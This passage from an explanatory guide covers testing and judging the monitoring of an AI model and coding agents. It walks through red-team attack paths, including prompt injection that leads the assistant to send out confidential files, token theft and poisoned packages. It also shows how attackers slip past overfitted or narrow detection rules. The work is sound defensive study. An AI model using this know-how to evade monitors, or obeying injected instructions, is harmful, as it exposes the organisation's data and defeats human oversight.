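The quickest way to improve path C's score would be to add a rule that raises an alert whenever a computer contacts the testers' address. If the records arrived, the next ten runs would all raise an alert, but a real attacker, using a different address, would raise none. This kind of false repair usually happens by accident, when a rule writer has the test records open and picks the detail that stands out most.

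Abbasi and colleagues found that five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions in AgentDojo, a public set of recorded agent sessions, and in none of the harmless ones. A rule that searches for those phrases looks convincing because it separates the two almost perfectly, but an attacker has no reason to use those phrases. The researchers also trained detectors on a different set of sessions and tested them on AgentDojo. None did better than chance, including one that had been nearly perfect on its original data.

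Detection rules can be too narrow even when they weren't written for a test. Uetz, Herzog and colleagues analysed a set of widely used SIEM rules and found that attackers could easily evade almost half of them.

To expose a false repair, the testers withhold at least one variant from the rule writers. This variant must cause the same harm but differ in the features the rule checks. For path C, the withheld package might send the key to a different address through a different program. After the repair, the testers run the old variants and the withheld one. If only the old ones raise alerts, the rule is too specific to the variants its writers saw.

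Catching one held-back variant is weak evidence that a rule works. A rule that catches half of all variants will pass one check half the time, but three in a row only one time in eight (0.5³). Once the rule writers have studied a variant to improve their rule, it is no longer held back, so the testers need a new one.

A rule can also pass every variant by being too broad. The team could drop the attachment condition from A4, so that it fires whenever the assistant writes to a new domain. Suppose the assistant sends outsiders 2,800 messages without attachments in a week, and 1% go to new domains. That adds 28 false alerts to the seven from the test week, for a total of 35, five times as many. A better rule would fire when the assistant retrieves a confidential file and then writes to a new domain in the same conversation. This covers pasted text as well as attachments, but it needs the file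 identifiers that A3 is missing, so the team has to repair the document service's log first.

### When to test again

A repair always needs a retest. So do several changes that can break monitoring without anyone touching it.

| Change | What can go wrong | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The assistant carries out the attack in a way that no rule expects | All variants of path A |
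| New tool or permission | An attack gains a step that no rule covers, or false alarms rise | Every path that could use it |
| Changed log format | A rule looks for a field that no longer exists | One single-step test for each rule that reads the log |
| Edited rule | The rule stops catching attacks that it used to catch | All variants for that rule, and the count of false alarms |
| New team or shift pattern | Alerts wait longer, or nobody may contain the attack | One unannounced run |

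A new model can affect detection even if the company's logs and rules stay the same. If the next version of the assistant tends to paste text instead of attaching files, the old A4 will miss more attacks. At Uber, Li and colleagues keep their detector on fixed versions of its models and prompts, and rerun two sets of test attacks before changing a model or prompt.

A detector trained on old tools can raise more false alarms when new ones replace them. Abbasi and colleagues hid tool names from a detector to simulate a company that had replaced its tools. When the detector recognised none of the names, the share of harmless sessions it flagged rose from 19% to 66%.

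Broken log fields are easier to miss because they stop alerts from firing. Enterprise Security Tech reports that 13% of companies' detection rules can never fire, for reasons such as missing fields. A small daily test catches many of these failures. Each morning, a script at the example company has the invented employee ask the assistant to mail one decoy to the test domain, then removes the domain from A4's list of known ones. If no alert arrives within five minutes, the script notifies the rule writers, who can start by checking whether the message was sent.

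## Judging whether coverage is adequate

Many security teams show their coverage with a chart of ATT&CK in which every technique that has a detection rule is green. Before its red-team test, the example company had at least one rule for each of the three paths. Such a chart would therefore have shown some green on all three, even though Path C went unnoticed in nine runs out of ten.

### What a green square means

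A square on a coverage heatmap turns green when somebody labels a detection rule with the name of an attack technique. The label doesn't show whether the rule has ever fired, how many forms of the technique it catches, or how often it raises false alarms. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) points out that two organisations can show the same technique as green and have very different abilities to detect it.

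*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) studied the labels on rules from three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, as of October 2022. Each product had rules for 48% to 55% of the ATT&CK techniques. Splunk and Elastic also rate the risk behind each rule, and their high-risk rules alone covered only 25% and 26% of the techniques. About half the techniques those two products covered therefore had only lower-risk rules, whose alerts a busy analyst would probably leave until last.

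Of the 191 techniques, 53 had no rule in any of the products, often for good reasons. The researchers found no effective way to detect 21 of them, and others happen on systems the products don't monitor. One of the 53 is the theft of application access tokens, the first step in path B, which Virkud and colleagues put among the techniques that depend on which services a customer uses. A company could add a poor rule for this technique to turn its square green on the coverage chart, but that would make its monitoring noisier.

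The labels are also inconsistent. The researchers found 37 threats, such as a piece of malware or a criminal group, named in the rules of at least two of the products. For 19 of these threats, no two products shared a technique label. Elastic and Splunk had nearly identical rules for suspicious use of nslookup, a tool for looking up internet addresses, but Elastic labelled its rule as a sign that an attacker was controlling the computer, while Splunk labelled its rule as a sign of data theft.

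The products have changed since 2022, so the percentages are probably out of date. Newer figures could still be misread in the way that worried the researchers. A company that assesses cyber risk told them that its customers take 90% coverage of ATT&CK to mean "90% secure".

Coverage can also be measured across computers instead of techniques. Under the Western Australian Government's *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)*, an organisation that collects logs from eight of its ten machines has 80% coverage. This figure is also useful because one of the misses on path C came from a computer that had stopped forwarding its log.

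### How hard a rule is to evade

A detection rule can work perfectly in a test and still be easy to avoid. David Bianco's "Pyramid of Pain" ranks the traces of an attack by how hard they are for the attacker to change. In 2023, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense turned this idea into a scoring method for detection rules called Summiting the Pyramid. *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025) has five levels, which the Center developed for ordinary computers and networks but which apply fairly well to agents.

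| Level | What the rule depends on | A rule of this kind at the example company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short-lived values that an attacker can change at almost no cost | A computer contacts the address that the testers used |
| 2 | A tool that the attacker brings along | A file contains a phrase from the poisoned package's code |
| 3 | A tool that was already there | The company's own installer fetches a package with unusual options |
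| 4 | Behaviour that some ways of carrying out the technique share | The assistant attaches a file to a message for a new domain |
| 5 | Behaviour that no way of carrying out the technique can avoid | Confidential text leaves for an outside address |

The old rule, A4, is at level 4, and an attack got past it when the assistant pasted the text instead of attaching a file. The proposed replacement is closer to level 5, but an attacker could still avoid it by using a known supplier's mailbox.

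Moving up the levels usually lowers precision, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Definitions* page defines as the share of matched events that are malicious. A rule that matches one known malicious file is nearly always right when it fires. A rule that fired whenever the assistant wrote to an outsider would be very hard to evade on path A, but it would fire on hundreds of ordinary messages a week.

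In September 2026 the Center added a measure called implementation coverage, which counts the distinct ways of carrying out a technique that a company can detect. For example, an attacker can create a scheduled task in Windows through PowerShell, through the command line, with a task file or by editing the Registry, where Windows stores its settings. If the Center knows of eight implementations and a company's rules detect two, the company has 2/8 coverage. The old chart would have shown one green square. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) had already called for a finer unit like this, because products' detection of the same technique varied so much from one MITRE evaluation to the next. On path A, attaching and pasting are two implementations of the last step, and the old A4 detected one of them.

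The Center also released a calculator that reads a company's rules and works out these scores. It is a big improvement on the coloured chart, but it can count only implementations that somebody has catalogued, and its detailed data on logs cover Windows, so it is of little use for the assistant. It also doesn't run the rules, so the example company's rule for path C would have received the same score before and after someone set the monitoring software to ignore the coding agent.

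### Weighted coverage and a floor for each path

Test results allow a more direct measure. Weighted coverage multiplies each path's weight by the share of its runs that raised an alert, then adds the results:

weighted coverage = w_A × a_A + w_B × a_B + w_C × a_C

With the weights from the shortlist and the alert rates from the red-team test, the example company gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.65.

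Monitoring catches path C, the most damaging of the three, only one time in ten, but a manager who saw only this figure might conclude that it catches about two in three attacks of any kind. The company could raise its score to 0.76 by improving detection to 100% on path A and 80% on path B, without improving it on path C. The score also depends on weights that the team partly guessed. With equal weights, the current score would be 0.53.

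A company should therefore set a floor for each path as well as a target for the average. The floor can differ between paths. On path A, an attacker may need many attempts, and one alert can expose the whole campaign. If 60% of attempts raise an alert and the attempts are independent, the chance that five in a row go unnoticed is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. On path C, an attacker may need only one attempt, because a single package can collect every key on a developer's computer. If the company has to choose, it should set the higher floor for path C.

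The average is still useful for planning repairs. Raising path C from 10% to 90% would add 0.16 to the score, compared with 0.09 for raising path B to 90% and 0.05 for raising path A to 100%.

### How little twenty runs prove

Path A raised an alert in 18 of 20 runs, or 90%. The true rate, which the company would see if it could repeat the test thousands of times under the same conditions, may be well above or below that. The usual formula for the uncertainty is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of runs. Here it gives a range of 77% to 103%, but a rate can't exceed 100%. If all ten of ten runs raise an alert, the formula gives a range of zero width, which wrongly implies that the rule never fails.

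Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated data for which they knew the true rate. A 95% interval should contain the true rate 95% of the time. With 100 trials, the formula's intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer trials it did worse. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or one that Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

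interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. The example company's results then look like this:

| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Path A, counted by run | 18 of 20 (90%) | 70% to 97% |
| Path A, counted by variant | 4 of 5 (80%) | 38% to 96% |
| Path B | 6 of 10 (60%) | 31% to 83% |
| Path C | 1 of 10 (10%) | 2% to 40% |

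In the count by variant, a variant is covered only if all four of its runs raised an alert. The interval for this count is much wider because repeat runs of one variant add little information. Bowyer and colleagues describe the same problem in tests with several questions about one passage of text. The better description of path A lies somewhere between the two rows.

The intervals are wide, but the upper end of path C's interval is only 40%, so its monitoring is poor under any reasonable reading. The test did not show whether path A's monitoring is good or only fair.

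A perfect score also doesn't show that monitoring catches every attack. If 30 independent trials produce no misses, the 3/n rule used earlier for injected emails puts the upper limit on the miss rate at 3/30, or 10%. Showing that monitoring misses fewer than 1% of attacks would take about 300 independent trials without a miss, far more than most companies will run.

Harmless trials are much easier to collect, and the same arithmetic applies to false alarms. *BACGUARD* (2026), which describes a filter against requests for data a user has no right to see, reports no false alarms in 1,732 realistic requests, with an upper limit of 0.22%. The limit is worth reporting because, at that rate, a service with 100,000 requests a day could have 220 false alarms daily.

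### Variants are not a sample of attackers

These intervals are valid only if the trials are a random sample of the attacks the company wants to know about. The testers couldn't draw a random sample because nobody has a list of future attacks on the assistant. Instead, they chose five variants that they could think of and had time to run.

The 90% for path A depends directly on that choice. Monitoring raised an alert in every run of four variants and in half the runs of the fifth, which put the instruction in an attached document. If s is the share of attackers who use attached documents, the alert rate is:

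alert rate = 1 − 0.5 × s

The testers used each variant equally often, so documents made up a fifth of the attacks (s = 0.2) and the rate was 90%. If half of real attackers used documents, the rate would be 75%, and if all of them did, it would be 50%. Running the same variants more times would only make the 90% estimate more precise.

Attackers also don't choose attacks at random. An attacker who learns that documents get through will keep using them, and may find a variant that monitoring never catches. For this reason, Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, describes detection rates measured on fixed, published attacks as upper bounds. The company should likewise report that the interval for path A describes only these five variants, and that a determined attacker would probably evade monitoring more often. The team can add the result for the worst variant, 50%, which doesn't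 depend on guessing what attackers prefer.

### Alerts that fail together

Several alert rules on an attack path are less likely to catch an attack if they can fail for the same reason. Suppose a path has three rules, each with a 50% chance of firing. If they are independent, the chance that at least one fires is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If all three read the same log and that log arrives only half the time, they fire together or not at all, and the chance is 50%, the same as with one rule.

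Most real cases fall in between. Suppose the log arrives 62.5% of the time and, when it does, each of three rules independently has an 80% chance of firing. Each rule still fires half the time overall, but the chance of at least one alert is 0.625 × (1 − 0.2³), or 62%.

Detections for different techniques often depend on the same log. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, counted how many ATT&CK techniques each kind of record can help detect. Records of new processes (programs that start running) can help detect 452, more than twice as many as the next kind. A company could mark much of its coverage chart green using that one log, then lose most of that coverage if the log stopped.

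The example company can check its own results for dependence between the rules' misses. On path A, rule A1 missed four of the 20 runs and A4 missed two. If the misses were unrelated, both rules would miss the same run 2% of the time (0.2 × 0.1), or less than one run in 20. Both of A4's misses were in runs that A1 had also missed, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. The attached document may therefore have made the assistant more likely to paste the text, but two misses are too few to be sure.

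When the team counts alert points, it should list the log, forwarding program and search system that each rule depends on. Rules that depend on the same parts should count as one. On path C, this would have shown that every rule about a developer's computer relied on the monitoring software that ignored the coding agent.

### Alerts that come too late

An alert protects the data only if a person or software can act on it before the data leave. Rule A4 fires after the assistant has mailed the files, so the 90% alert rate for path A includes runs in which the alert came too late to prevent the theft. Such an alert still helps to limit further losses.

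Rule A1 fires earlier. In the run that the testers logged in detail, its alert came at 10:02:50, four minutes before the files left at 10:06:50. But the mail administrator has a full working day to open an A1 alert. Path A therefore scores 16 of 20 for alerts that came before the loss, but close to zero for alerts that anyone was likely to act on in time. A four-minute limit for the administrator would be unrealistic, but the client software could keep the assistant from reading a flagged email until someone has checked it.

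On path B, the company loses less if an analyst responds quickly. If the alert about the unfamiliar address fires when the attacker connects, and the attacker exports 400 documents an hour, an analyst who cancels the token 30 minutes later stops the export after 200 documents. On path C, the attacker already has the key by the time any alert fires, so none of that path's alerts count as protection.

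*StepShield* (2026), a set of tests for programs that watch AI agents, scores when a detector fires as well as whether it does. The example company likewise records the time between the first useful alert and the harm for each run. A negative number means the alert came after the harm. Delays can also arise before any rule runs, as on path B, where one record arrived 70 minutes late.

### How many alerts are real

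As with the phrase filter for incoming mail, most of a detector's alerts can be false simply because attacks are rare. Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 sessions and 10 of them are attacks. A detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions. It raises 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so an analyst who opens one of the 109 has about an 8% chance of finding an attack. In general:

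share of alerts that are real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (the share of sessions that are attacks), d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Perfect detection would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 8% to 9%, while halving false alarms would raise it to 15%. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only about one in 11,000 harmless sessions.

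*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about a small network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag no more than about one record in 100,000. Axelsson took studies of operators in power stations and paper mills to suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. There were no such experiments on security analysts at the time, so the exact threshold is uncertain. Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. The enormous logs that agents produce make this prediction look correct.

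*StepShield* reports that 60% of its best detector's alerts would be real "even at realistic base rates", but 8.1% of the sessions in its test were attacks. The detector catches 95.4% of attacks and flags 5.6% of harmless sessions. If one session in 10,000 were an attack, as in the example above, it would raise about 590 false alerts for each real one. The paper's weaker detector caught 86% of attacks but flagged 78% of harmless sessions, so it would be useless at either rate.

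The false-alarm rate also depends on the unit counted, because one session can contain many things to check. A detector that flags 0.1% of harmless tool results will flag about 1% of harmless sessions if each has ten results. Liu measured this effect by replaying the correct tool calls for simulated tasks that contained no attack. One widely used detector flagged 30% of the results but would have interrupted 69% of the tasks. Another gave its highest possible score to a message that said only that a password had been updated. Across 15 detectors, the false-alarm rate ranged from zero to more than 90%.

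Even a modest false-alarm rate produces a lot of work at the example company's volume. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a combined defence that wrongly flags 5.7% of legitimate documents. At that rate, the 400,000 outside emails that the assistant reads each month would produce 22,800 false alarms. No team could read all the flagged emails, but software could give them extra checks automatically, which is partly how that defence works.

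The company can learn almost nothing about its monitoring from a quiet week. In the same 100,000 sessions, a detector that catches nine of the ten attacks misses one, so 99.999% of the sessions without an alert are harmless. If the detector were broken and caught none, 99.99% would still be harmless.

Defenders can respond to base rates by waiting for a second sign before they act. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses such waiting policies, since acting on every alert takes a lot of resources and ignoring alerts makes the detector pointless. Waiting suits path B, where a suspicious connection may be innocent but a bulk export soon afterwards probably isn't. It is a poor choice for path C, because the keys are gone within moments. Combining two conditions in one rule, as the planned replacement for A4 does, also cuts false alarms, but the rule fails whenever either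 record is missing.

### A decision rule written before the test

Judging whether coverage is adequate requires someone to decide what results on the measures above would be good enough. The example company wrote its decision rule on the day it finished the prediction tables. The numbers in the rule are judgments, and another company could reasonably choose different ones.

| Part of the rule | What the company wrote |
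|---|---|
| Level on the outcome scale | "Alerted" in announced runs, "investigated" in unannounced runs |
| Floor for each path | At least 80% of runs reach that level, and the Wilson interval starts at 50% or higher |
| Time limit | An analyst opens the alert within 15 minutes on path A and 30 minutes on paths B and C, by day and by night |
| Alert load | Each path's rules raise no more than three high-priority alerts a day on harmless activity |
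| Expiry | Three months after the test, or as soon as a change calls for a retest |
| Remaining risk | The chief operating officer accepts it in writing, with an end date, or orders a change |

The interval condition prevents a path from passing because of a few lucky runs. Four alerts in five runs would meet the 80% requirement, but the interval would start at 38%. With ten runs, a path needs nine alerts to pass, because the interval for eight starts at 49%. With 20 runs, it needs 16 alerts.

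Missing information counts as a failure to pass. Otherwise a company could improve its results by leaving out the unannounced run at night.

The rule names the chief operating officer as the person who can accept the risk, because that officer can pay for repairs and is responsible for the losses. The security team shouldn't accept it, since the team would be judging its own work, and neither should the assistant's owner, who has a reason to keep the assistant running. The team reports the result together with a list of alerts that would come too late to protect anything, because the officer needs to see both.

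| | Path A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Passed (90%, interval from 70%) | Failed (60%, interval from 31%) | Failed (10%, interval from 2%) |
| Time limit | Passed by day (11 minutes), failed at night (48 minutes) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Alert load | Passed (seven A4 alerts in five working days) | Not measured | Not measured |
| Could anyone have stopped the loss? | No, with the current procedure | Partly | No |
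| Decision | Adequate by day only | Not adequate | Not adequate |

None of the three paths passes completely. On path A, the chief operating officer doesn't want to pay for a larger night shift, so the company instead sets the client software to hold any file the assistant tries to send to a new domain at night until an analyst releases it in the morning. This affects few messages, so the delay causes little disruption. It also protects the files, whereas a faster analyst would only have limited further losses. An attack that makes the assistant paste the text instead of sending the file would still get through. The officer accepts that risk for one month, the time the department that runs the document service needs to repair its log.

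On path B, the company limits what a stolen token can access until the rules pass a retest. On path C, the officer refuses to accept the risk, so the company removes saved keys from the computers where coding agents run and lets the agents install packages only from an approved list. These changes reduce the damage an attack could do but don't improve monitoring, so path C remains "not adequate" until the company monitors the agents and tests the path again.

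A company can reasonably decide to run a system whose monitoring is inadequate, perhaps because its defences block the attack or because it has little to lose. It should base that decision on those reasons, not on a more generous interpretation of the test results.

### Teaching to the test

Detection rules that work only on the test are usually accidental, but a pass mark gives rule writers a reason to write them deliberately. One objection to pass marks is that a team without one would look for weaknesses more honestly.

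Research on prompt-injection detectors strongly supports this objection. Liu set each detector to flag only 1% of harmless texts and compared how many attacks it caught on different public test sets. PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in one set, the best result of all 15 detectors, but only 2% of those in another. Its makers had trained it on more than a thousand examples from the first set. They had kept the test attacks out of the training data, as is standard practice, but the training examples were the same kinds of emails and tables, with attacks inserted in the same way.

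Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the effect across 18 collections of attacks and harmless text. The score was the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless text. One detector scored 0.996 when the test texts came from the same collections as the training texts, but 0.912 when they came from a collection left out of the training. The score fell partly because the detectors had learned to recognise the collections. A program trained to guess which collection a text came from was right up to 96.6% of the time.

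Fomin's method also suggests a good answer to the objection. Holding back one variant, as the company does after a repair, is not enough if it closely resembles the others. The testers should hold back a whole family of attacks, such as every variant in which the instruction arrives in a calendar invitation, and someone outside the rule-writing team should choose it. The company then reports separate alert rates for the familiar variants and the held-back family. If these are 95% and 50%, the rules are fitted too closely to the familiar variants, and the company should compare the lower rate with the floor. The held-back family will be small, so the interval around its alert rate will be wide.

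The limit on alert load also makes cheating harder, because a rule that flags nearly everything would exceed it. The false-alarm figure is more dependable than the alert rate because it is measured on the company's ordinary traffic and doesn't depend on what an attacker does. In Liu's tests, detectors that raised many false alarms on one simulated agent's data tended to do so on the other's, but their detection rankings changed a good deal.

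Doing without a pass mark wouldn't remove the temptation, because the same people would decide after the test whether 60% was acceptable, with the cost of repairs in mind and no earlier promise to compare the score with. The pressure grows when the score affects someone's pay or a contest between departments, so the example company uses it for neither. The company also publishes the list of missed attacks internally, on the same page as the score.
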